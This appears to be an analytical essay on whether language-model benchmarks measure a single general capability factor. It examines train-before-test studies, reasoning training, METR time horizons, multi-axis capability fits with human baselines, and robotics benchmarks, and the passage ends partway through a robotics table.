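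Developers prepare their models for benchmarks to different degrees, even when no test questions have leaked into the training data. A model that has practised thousands of similar multiple-choice questions has an advantage on a multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, and argue that it may explain why one model family seems better than another. They propose giving every model the same relevant practice before testing it.

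Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 24 benchmarks and 61 open models, which came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training questions, used separate validation questions to choose the best version of each model, and then tested that version. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each model-benchmark pair.

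Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 afterwards, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before and about 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had looked like an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

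The factors changed too:

| Models | Stage | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | Before fine-tuning | 70% | 13% |
| All 61 | After fine-tuning | 86% | 7% |
| Qwen only | Before fine-tuning | 74% | 9% |
| Qwen only | After fine-tuning | 93% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what they call model potential, and that the smaller components may reflect differences in exposure to the test tasks. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen family of models show that the general factor doesn't come only from differences between developers, and that a second component can appear within a single family.

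To check whether fine-tuning had simply made the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Much of the common factor was therefore present before fine-tuning. The agreement was weaker for instruction-trained models, at 0.51, probably because instruction training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores.

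*Train-before-Test* supports the deep view more than the contingent one. If each benchmark measured a skill that took extensive separate training, a modest amount of fine-tuning would not have brought the rankings so close together. The result also suggests that many small factors in published analyses reflect what developers chose to train for. A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on a training set and also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together.

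The support has limits, though. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component after fine-tuning rises with the compute used for pretraining. The same pattern would appear if the benchmarks measured many separate skills and larger models learned each one better from the same practice. Many of the 61 models are also closely related, since 26 are Qwen models and 24 are instruction-trained versions of others in the sample. In 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the model chooses among fixed answers instead of writing its own, so the results may not carry over to agents. Researchers also cannot check the results on most leading closed models, because the developers restrict fine-tuning.

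Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for every benchmark. They showed that a model that learns one task well tends to learn the others well, but they did not show that learning one task improves the others. Burnham's two worlds differ on whether it does. Testing this requires training a model on one skill, such as mathematics, and measuring how its other skills change.

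## Has training for reasoning separated mathematics and coding from knowledge?

Since late 2024, developers have built "reasoning models", the first of which was OpenAI's o1, by putting much of their training effort into a few skills, mainly mathematics and coding. This makes it possible to check whether other skills improve as well.

A language model gets its broad base of knowledge from pretraining on a large body of text, as Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* explains. Reasoning training comes later and uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

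advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model sees no new text about the world, so it should mostly get better at using the knowledge it already has. It also learns to reason at length before replying. That helps with a proof or a program, where each step builds on the last, but it should do little for a question about a single fact.

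Training for reasoning can temporarily change the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose mathematics, coding and knowledge scores all correlate at 0.8. Half the models, chosen regardless of ability, then receive training that adds two standard deviations to their mathematics and coding scores and nothing to their knowledge scores. The correlation between mathematics and coding rises to (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9, while their correlations with knowledge fall to 0.8 / √2 = 0.57. Once the other half receive the same training, every correlation returns to 0.8.

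### Krakauer's evidence for a split

Krakauer's analysis of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is the best-known argument that the general factor has weakened. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance on five benchmarks when all periods are combined, but its share on four of them (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) changes over time:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
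|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that a second factor appeared in the last period, separating "depth of search" (MATH and GPQA Diamond) from "breadth of recall" (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval). But the four benchmarks in this analysis don't include GPQA Diamond, so MATH is the only measure of "depth of search" here. The 64% share is also close to what random scores from four models would give.

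The second eigenvalue of 1.88 is also weak evidence. Krakauer's formula divides by N when standardising the scores but by N − 1 afterwards, which inflates the eigenvalues by a third when there are four models. Without this inflation, the second eigenvalue is 1.41, and random scores for four models would often give one above 1.

The earlier fall is based on slightly more data, but it came too soon for reasoning training to have caused it. On all five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in the period ending in March 2024 to 77% in the period ending that September, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to laboratories specialising, for example by tuning models for code. However, the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, so ceiling effects may have contributed. Chance could also have contributed, because the two shares correspond to average correlations of about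 0.89 and 0.72, and the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.89 from seven models runs from 0.41 to 0.98.

Krakauer also looked for groups of benchmarks by removing either the release-date trend or the first component. These are some of the resulting correlations, from 19 models:

| Pair | Trend removed | First component removed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.90 | +0.53 |
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.86 | +0.59 |
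| MMLU and MATH | 0.76 to 0.79 | −0.35 |
| MMLU and HumanEval | 0.76 to 0.79 | −0.40 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | 0.47 | −0.80 |

With the first component removed, seven of the ten correlations are negative, and Krakauer concludes that "Knowledge trades off against code". But subtracting a component with nearly equal weights creates negative correlations, as in the earlier example with four benchmarks. With five benchmarks, this effect by itself would make the correlations average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

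The two positive pairs are more informative, but they don't separate mathematics and coding from knowledge. They divide the benchmarks in the same way as Krakauer's second component, which may only reflect difficulty. MMLU, the closest to a knowledge test in the set, correlates about equally with the other four once the trend is removed. The pairs are also not very stable. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13 between the two seven-model periods, though among ten pairs, one change of that size could be chance.

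Coding does look separate in a set of six benchmarks that includes MMLU-Pro. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has a weight of only 0.20 on the first component, and its correlation with MMLU-Pro is 0.04. But only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks, so the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about −0.64 to 0.69. Krakauer's parallel analysis did not support a second component in any set of models large enough to test.

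### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor avoids most of the problems of a small, mixed sample. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest reasoning setting gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows which older model each reasoning model came from.

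Models whose reasoning can be switched off give a cleaner comparison, because their stored knowledge is the same with and without reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced several models to leave their reasoning blank and tested them on MATH and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without access to documents.

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Odds multiplied by |
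|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH | 25.9% | 80.9% | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 1.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | MATH | 71.6% | 85.8% | 2.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 1.7 |

Reasoning helped more with mathematics, as expected, but the gains on trivia are surprisingly large. A third model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on either test. (A model can still work through a problem in its visible answer, so "off" may not mean that it does no reasoning at all.)

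Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall facts that require no deduction. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 mostly single-step factual questions. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one of the sets still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the words. Listing related facts also helped. They took those facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model then found more correct answers than it did with meaningless text of similar length.

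*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly distinguishes storing a fact from recalling it, and reports that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. A score on a closed-book knowledge test therefore depends on both storage and recall, and reasoning training can improve recall.

Developers can also train retrieval directly. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, rewarding correct answers, and GPT-OSS-20B's score on unseen TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. Earlier reasoning training may therefore have had a weaker effect on knowledge partly because developers started with mathematics and code. But on SimpleQA, a much harder set of facts, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not a significant change. Better retrieval presumably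 helps little when the model never stored the answer.

### Does training on mathematics improve coding?

If mathematics and coding form a single residual factor because they use the same skill, training on one should improve the other. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 13.0% to 55.7%. It also raised the model's scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 29.7% to 40.6%, and on GPQA Diamond from 42.6% to 57.7%. The score on HEAD-QA, which tests medical knowledge, rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

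The results depended heavily on the training method. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, reached 52.0% on AIME, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 21.9%. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference between the two methods among more than 20 published reasoning models.

Their summary figure for transfer is less convincing. It is the average relative gain on other reasoning tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, which comes to about 80%. It would be about 15% without one planning test, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. In a later study, the same base model scored 54.3% on ACPBench before any extra training, so much of the original gain probably came from learning how to present the answer.

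In that later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on the same mathematics problems. They also trained a version of Qwen on a mixture that added 5,000 coding problems.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma, before | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 46.2% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
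| LiveCodeBench | 29.4% | 35.3% | 36.7% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| CodeContests | 21.0% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% | 47.3% | 49.7% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1% | 37.0% | 36.7% | 39.2% | 38.7% |

For Qwen, mathematics training improved coding somewhat, and adding code improved mathematics a lot. Its HEAD-QA score barely changed. HEAD-QA is the best knowledge test in the table because Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored it from the probabilities that the model gave each option, so the model could not reason before answering. Gemma hardly improved in mathematics, so there was little improvement to transfer. The researchers appear to have trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

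They also compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after the mathematics training. The average number of distinct strategies in 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only 12.7% of the responses after training used a strategy the model hadn't already tried on the same problem before training. The training seems mostly to have changed which existing methods the model chose. If so, mathematics training helps coding when both reward the same methods and hurts it when they don't.

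An experiment with a smaller model offers apparent evidence against a shared skill, but the result probably reflects a change in how the model responded to prompt formats. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that mathematics training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on two coding tests from 67.5% to 60.6%. Its score on HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its score on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. The model is unlikely to have become so much better and so much worse at writing short programs at the same time, and Li and colleagues gave it worked examples only on MBPP. They did find formatting errors when they trained the model on code and tested it on mathematics.

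Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared training on six subjects, with 3,000 problems for each. Scores in mathematics, coding and science all rose after training on other subjects, in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Models needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output. The researchers suggest that the first three subjects improve so easily because they appear often in pretraining. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter model: training in any of four domains raised mathematics scores, while improving at logic and puzzles mostly required training on those domains.

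Transfer between tasks may not reveal a common skill. If almost any reasoning practice improves mathematics, the practice may only be bringing out ability the model already had. Practice in writing programs also helps little with predicting what a program will output, which is odd if coding is a single skill.

### Knowledge tests and general indexes

AA-Omniscience is a more demanding test of knowledge than MMLU. Models answer 6,000 questions on 42 topics without tools and are told to abstain when unsure. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models' results with Artificial Analysis's general index, which then combined ten tests, many of them in mathematics, science and coding. They concluded that a high general score does not reliably predict strong knowledge.

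Most of their examples use the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and so depends on both knowledge and caution. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. On the rest, GPT-5 answered wrongly 81% of the time and Grok 4 64% of the time, so their indexes were about −10 and 0. A model that declined every question would also have scored 0 and come fourth.

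Plain accuracy is the fairer measure, and it also shows some sign of a split. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index, but Jackson and colleagues group its accuracy with that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was 16%. A model can evidently be good at reasoning tests while knowing far fewer facts than the leading models. Jackson and colleagues don't report a correlation between accuracy and the general index, so it is unclear how typical gpt-oss-120b is.

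### One residual factor or two?

In the training experiments, mathematics and short programming problems behave mostly like one group, but among finished models, mathematics and coding scores diverge. Coding and competition mathematics were at opposite ends of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor, and Epoch AI's mathematics and coding indexes had different leaders in September 2026. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the type of coding tested. A LiveCodeBench problem resembles a mathematics problem, with a short solution that a program can check, whereas newer coding benchmarks require changes to large existing projects. Two correlated residual factors therefore fit the evidence better than one, with competition programming closer to mathematics than software engineering is. How strongly the two factors correlate is still unknown.

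The separation from knowledge is probably only partly temporary. Some of it arose because certain models received reasoning training before others, and that part should fade as the training spreads and developers also use it to improve recall. But reasoning cannot retrieve a fact that the model never stored. As long as developers train both small and large models heavily for reasoning, some models will reason much better than their knowledge would suggest.

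Newer tests could measure this more directly. The current index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* no longer includes MATH-500, AIME, LiveCodeBench or MMLU-Pro, but it includes HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Both halves use open answers and the same marking method. If the two halves still ranked models from the same few months differently after a correction for random error, format and release date could not explain the difference.

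## Are agentic skills growing faster than the general factor?

Newer coding benchmarks are agentic, meaning the model has to explore a project, change it, run the tests and deal with whatever breaks, and each result affects what it should do next. A long-horizon task would take a skilled person hours or days and doesn't break down into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems doesn't qualify, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

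If agentic skills are growing faster than the general factor, a general index understates progress in them. But we can only tell which is growing faster if both are measured in comparable units, and the answer depends heavily on the choice of units.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI ability in units that people understand. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The professionals get the same instructions as the model and have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably need less time.

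METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length for people. The model's ability is α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. The chance of success is 50% where the right-hand side equals zero, so the time horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of two hours would then have these chances:

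| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | +1.8 | 86% |
| 1 hour | +0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

Its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

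In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

### Computing a residual trend

One way to compare agentic and general progress is to ask whether newer models do better on agentic tasks than their general scores predict. The analyst predicts each model's agentic score from its general score and plots the residuals against release date. The general score should exclude agentic benchmarks, or the analyst will be subtracting part of the agentic trend from itself. (The current Epoch Capabilities Index would need refitting for this, since it includes METR's time horizon.)

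Suppose that four models come out a year apart, and the prediction line uses only the first two:

| Year | General score | Agentic score | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 45% | 40% | +5 |
| 4 | 130 | 60% | 50% | +10 |

The residual rises, so agentic scores have outpaced what the earlier relation implied. If the analyst instead fits the line to all four models, as is usual, the residuals become +1.5, −2.0, −0.5 and +1.0, and their trend is zero. The general score rises by the same amount every year, so a line fitted to all the models accounts for the whole trend in the agentic score. A residual trend is informative only if the prediction comes from another source, such as earlier models or differences among models of the same age.

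The second option amounts to fitting

agentic score = a + b × general score + c × release date

Here c, the residual trend, is how much better this year's models are at agentic tasks than last year's models with the same general score. Estimating it requires both weak and strong models from the same period. Errors in the general score bias c upwards because they shrink b, and c then includes some of the improvement that is due to general ability. If a fifth of the variation in general scores among models of the same age is noise, b will be a fifth too small. Then c will equal a fifth of the trend in general ability, even if agentic and general ability are identical.

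The mix of developers can also create a trend. If the newest models in the sample are mostly Claude models, which tend to score high on agentic tasks, residuals will rise even if no developer's models have improved faster at agentic tasks than in general.

A residual is easier to interpret when divided by the standard deviation of residuals among models of the same age. If that standard deviation is 5 points, the year-4 model's +10 is two standard deviations, a large lead for a model of its general ability. The size of the lead also depends on the scale. Converting the agentic scores to logits before fitting raises the last two predictions from 40% and 50% to 42% and 56%, which removes about half of each residual.

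### Why "faster" needs a common unit

A factor has no natural unit, so analysts usually scale each one to have a standard deviation of 1 across the models in the sample. This makes a direct comparison of growth rates nearly meaningless, because it only compares how strongly each factor correlates with release date. For example, if release dates have a standard deviation of one year, a factor that correlates at 0.8 with release date rises by 0.8 standard deviations a year. An agentic factor based on noisy scores would seem to grow slowly just because noise weakens that correlation.

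Item response theory doesn't solve the problem, because distances on the Epoch index depend on the assumed curve. The time horizon looks more promising because minutes have a real zero, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that taking the minutes literally gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured on a log scale, the same update is an advance of 1.3 doublings.

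The essay also finds that on METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon goes with about 6 more percentage points of tasks solved. A series of models that steadily gained 18 points a year would double its horizon three times a year, so the same progress is linear in percentage points and exponential in horizon length. One explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, in which case the exponential reflects human completion times at least as much as AI. This seems right to me as a reading of the units, but the exponential is still important, because task length may be what matters to an employer who pays by the hour.

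Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every model. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line in log₂(t) did.

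The time horizon and the Epoch index both sped up in 2024, but the essay suggests that the same artefact of the tests could explain both, in which case their agreement wouldn't confirm that progress accelerated. METR's shortest tasks separate strong from weak models less sharply than its longer ones, so steady progress would seem to accelerate as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Similarly, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones in the Epoch index. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the arrival of reasoning models at about the same time could equally have caused a real acceleration.

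An analyst can avoid some of these difficulties by checking when models pass fixed human baselines on each skill, or by applying one metric to several domains and comparing the doubling times.

### Four axes and nine groups of people

The first of these comparisons grew out of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which placed human baselines on the single scale behind the Epoch index. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but hardly better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot produce both patterns, so in September 2026 the lab extended the index to four skills and included nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as additional test-takers.

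Each test-taker m has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark b has four positive loadings, λ₁ to λ₄, a difficulty d and a fixed guessing rate g. In symbols, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

A model's score on a benchmark depends on the sum of its four abilities, each weighted by how much the benchmark depends on it. An S-shaped curve converts the amount by which this sum exceeds the benchmark's difficulty into a score. The fit is Bayesian, with a separate noise level for each benchmark, as in the newer version of the Epoch index.

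The formula adds the skills together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That assumption is questionable for agentic work, where a model that can't click the right button may fail however well it reasons. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not produce stable values.

The scores fill only 6% of the matrix, and the fit must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs still differed after the lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and committees at least as good as their members. They produced the same axes only after the lab added an expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before, by more when more time separates them.

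| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA science subsets, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
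| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC (school science) | Unknown |

The best models' scores on the agentic axis showed no sign of slowing and seemed to accelerate with the latest releases. If the recent rate continued, the models would pass committees of domain experts on this axis by mid-2027. On the fluid intelligence axis, they would pass single experts by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028.

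These dates don't show that agentic skills are growing faster. The distance between two groups of people can differ from one axis to another, and if two skills grow at the same speed, the one that starts closer to the human level will pass it sooner. The expected improvement within model families also builds an upward trend into every axis. The lab reduced this effect by basing forecasts mainly on models with well-estimated abilities.

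The human baselines are weakest on the agentic axis. None of the three benchmarks that best define it has a human score in the lab's data. OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, has a human score of 72%, but it comes from people unfamiliar with the software. The experts' position on this axis probably depends heavily on the rule that they can't be worse than generalists.

The data only loosely determine these positions. Four of the ten runs produced the same axes as the other six and fitted the scores equally well, but placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and moved 18 older or small models. By those placements, the best models would soon be ahead of every human group at agentic work but still below average humans in fluid intelligence. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the majority version is 60% likely to be correct, because a run's solution can depend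 on where it starts.

The evidence for having more than one axis is stronger. For each number of axes, the lab estimated the probability of each score given the rest of the data, and added up the logarithms of those probabilities. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 (standard error 33) and three by 191 (standard error 14). Some of the gain over one axis may come from including people, whose profile is very different from that of AI models. The lab also entered each model's reasoning settings as separate test-takers, so when one score was removed, the same model's score at another setting often remained in the data, which a flexible formula can exploit.

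The "Legacy QA" axis is largely a product of missing data. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that most purely define it on models newer than mid-2024, and most of the models tested by then already scored around 90%. Newer models' positions on this axis therefore come from the assumption about model families. People appear ahead of AI on it only because the comparison stops with older models. The lab left the axis out of its forecasts and suggests running the old benchmarks on current models.

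### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applies one metric to several kinds of task, using data up to 2025. METR chose nine benchmarks that had public scores and at least rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. It analysed Tesla's self-driving data separately.

When METR had results for single tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted both the horizon and the slope β. When it had only a total score, it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. The second method works best when the horizon is near the typical task length. If every task took 10 minutes and a model scored 65%, the method would estimate a horizon of about 20 minutes, but if the true β were 1.2, the horizon would be about 14 minutes. At a score of 90%, the two figures would be about 126 and 36 minutes.

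| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

METR's software tasks are agentic, while the mathematics and science questions mostly are not, yet the software horizon grew at a middling rate for the group. Computer use is also agentic, and its horizon grew at a similar pace but was about 50 times shorter. That gap is 5.6 doublings, or about two years at 4.3 months each. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that agentic skills as a whole were growing faster than others. The domains differed more in the length of their horizons than in how fast they grew.

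The computer-use estimate is shaky because it relies on an assumed β and may be sensitive to clicking accuracy. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so better clicking alone could lengthen the horizon a great deal. The horizons are also only a few minutes long, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings on software tasks require less progress. If the same is true of computer use, progress there could be slower despite similar doubling times.

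Doubling times also depend on the estimated task lengths. For a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then raised its time estimates for the hard questions further because fewer people solve them. With an assumed ratio of 25, the same scores would have given a doubling time roughly 30% shorter.

The time-horizon metric works poorly for video benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take long to answer, since a viewer can skip to the relevant part. METR excludes benchmarks where length predicts difficulty this weakly. It also cautions that benchmark creators may favour domains where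 they expect rapid progress, which would make fast growth look more widespread than it is.

### The latest figures and the limits of the tasks

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so a large share of the 228 tasks no longer helped to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

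On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the longest time horizons, for models including GPT-6 Astra, had reached about a working week and were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. That is faster than the seven-month doubling time since 2019, but close to the four-month doubling time that METR had already seen since 2024. Without equally recent figures for other domains, the update can't show whether agentic skills have improved faster than skills in those domains.

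The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount changes all the horizons by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look too short and recent progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

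METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, with clearer goals that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check success, so agents may improve fastest on tasks like METR's.

The November update therefore includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how good models' judgment is, not how fast it is improving, but they suggest that agentic ability may be more than one skill. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the measured pace of agentic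 progress will depend on how much of each the tasks require.

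## Which separate factors appear in science, language, vision and robotics benchmarks?

Scores on robotics benchmarks might rise and fall together only because generally capable models do better on all of them, even if the benchmarks don't measure a separate robotics skill. To check, an analyst can estimate the general factor from benchmarks outside robotics, subtract its effect from the robotics scores, and see which of them still correlate. Any remaining correlation could come from a real robotics skill, but also from a shared answer format, grader or source of questions.

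### Robotics

The clearest test of this kind covers "physical AI" models, which are meant to understand physical space well enough to guide a robot. For *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks and ran many of the missing evaluations themselves. The rank correlations between benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.487, and the first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance.

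That component mostly measures general capability. Navasardyan and Davtyan found a rank correlation of 0.95 between it and the first component of nine benchmarks that don't target spatial reasoning, such as MMLU-Pro and a test of reading documents. When they subtracted this outside component from every physical benchmark, the average correlation between them fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs with a correlation above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6.

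Even 0.250 probably overstates the remaining correlation. It averages the correlations' absolute values, and with about 45 models, completely unrelated scores would give about 0.12. Many models also lacked some of the nine general scores, so part of their general capability may have stayed in the residuals. The last column of the table covers only the 32 models with at least four of the nine scores.

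| Pair of benchmarks | Before | After | After, 32 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
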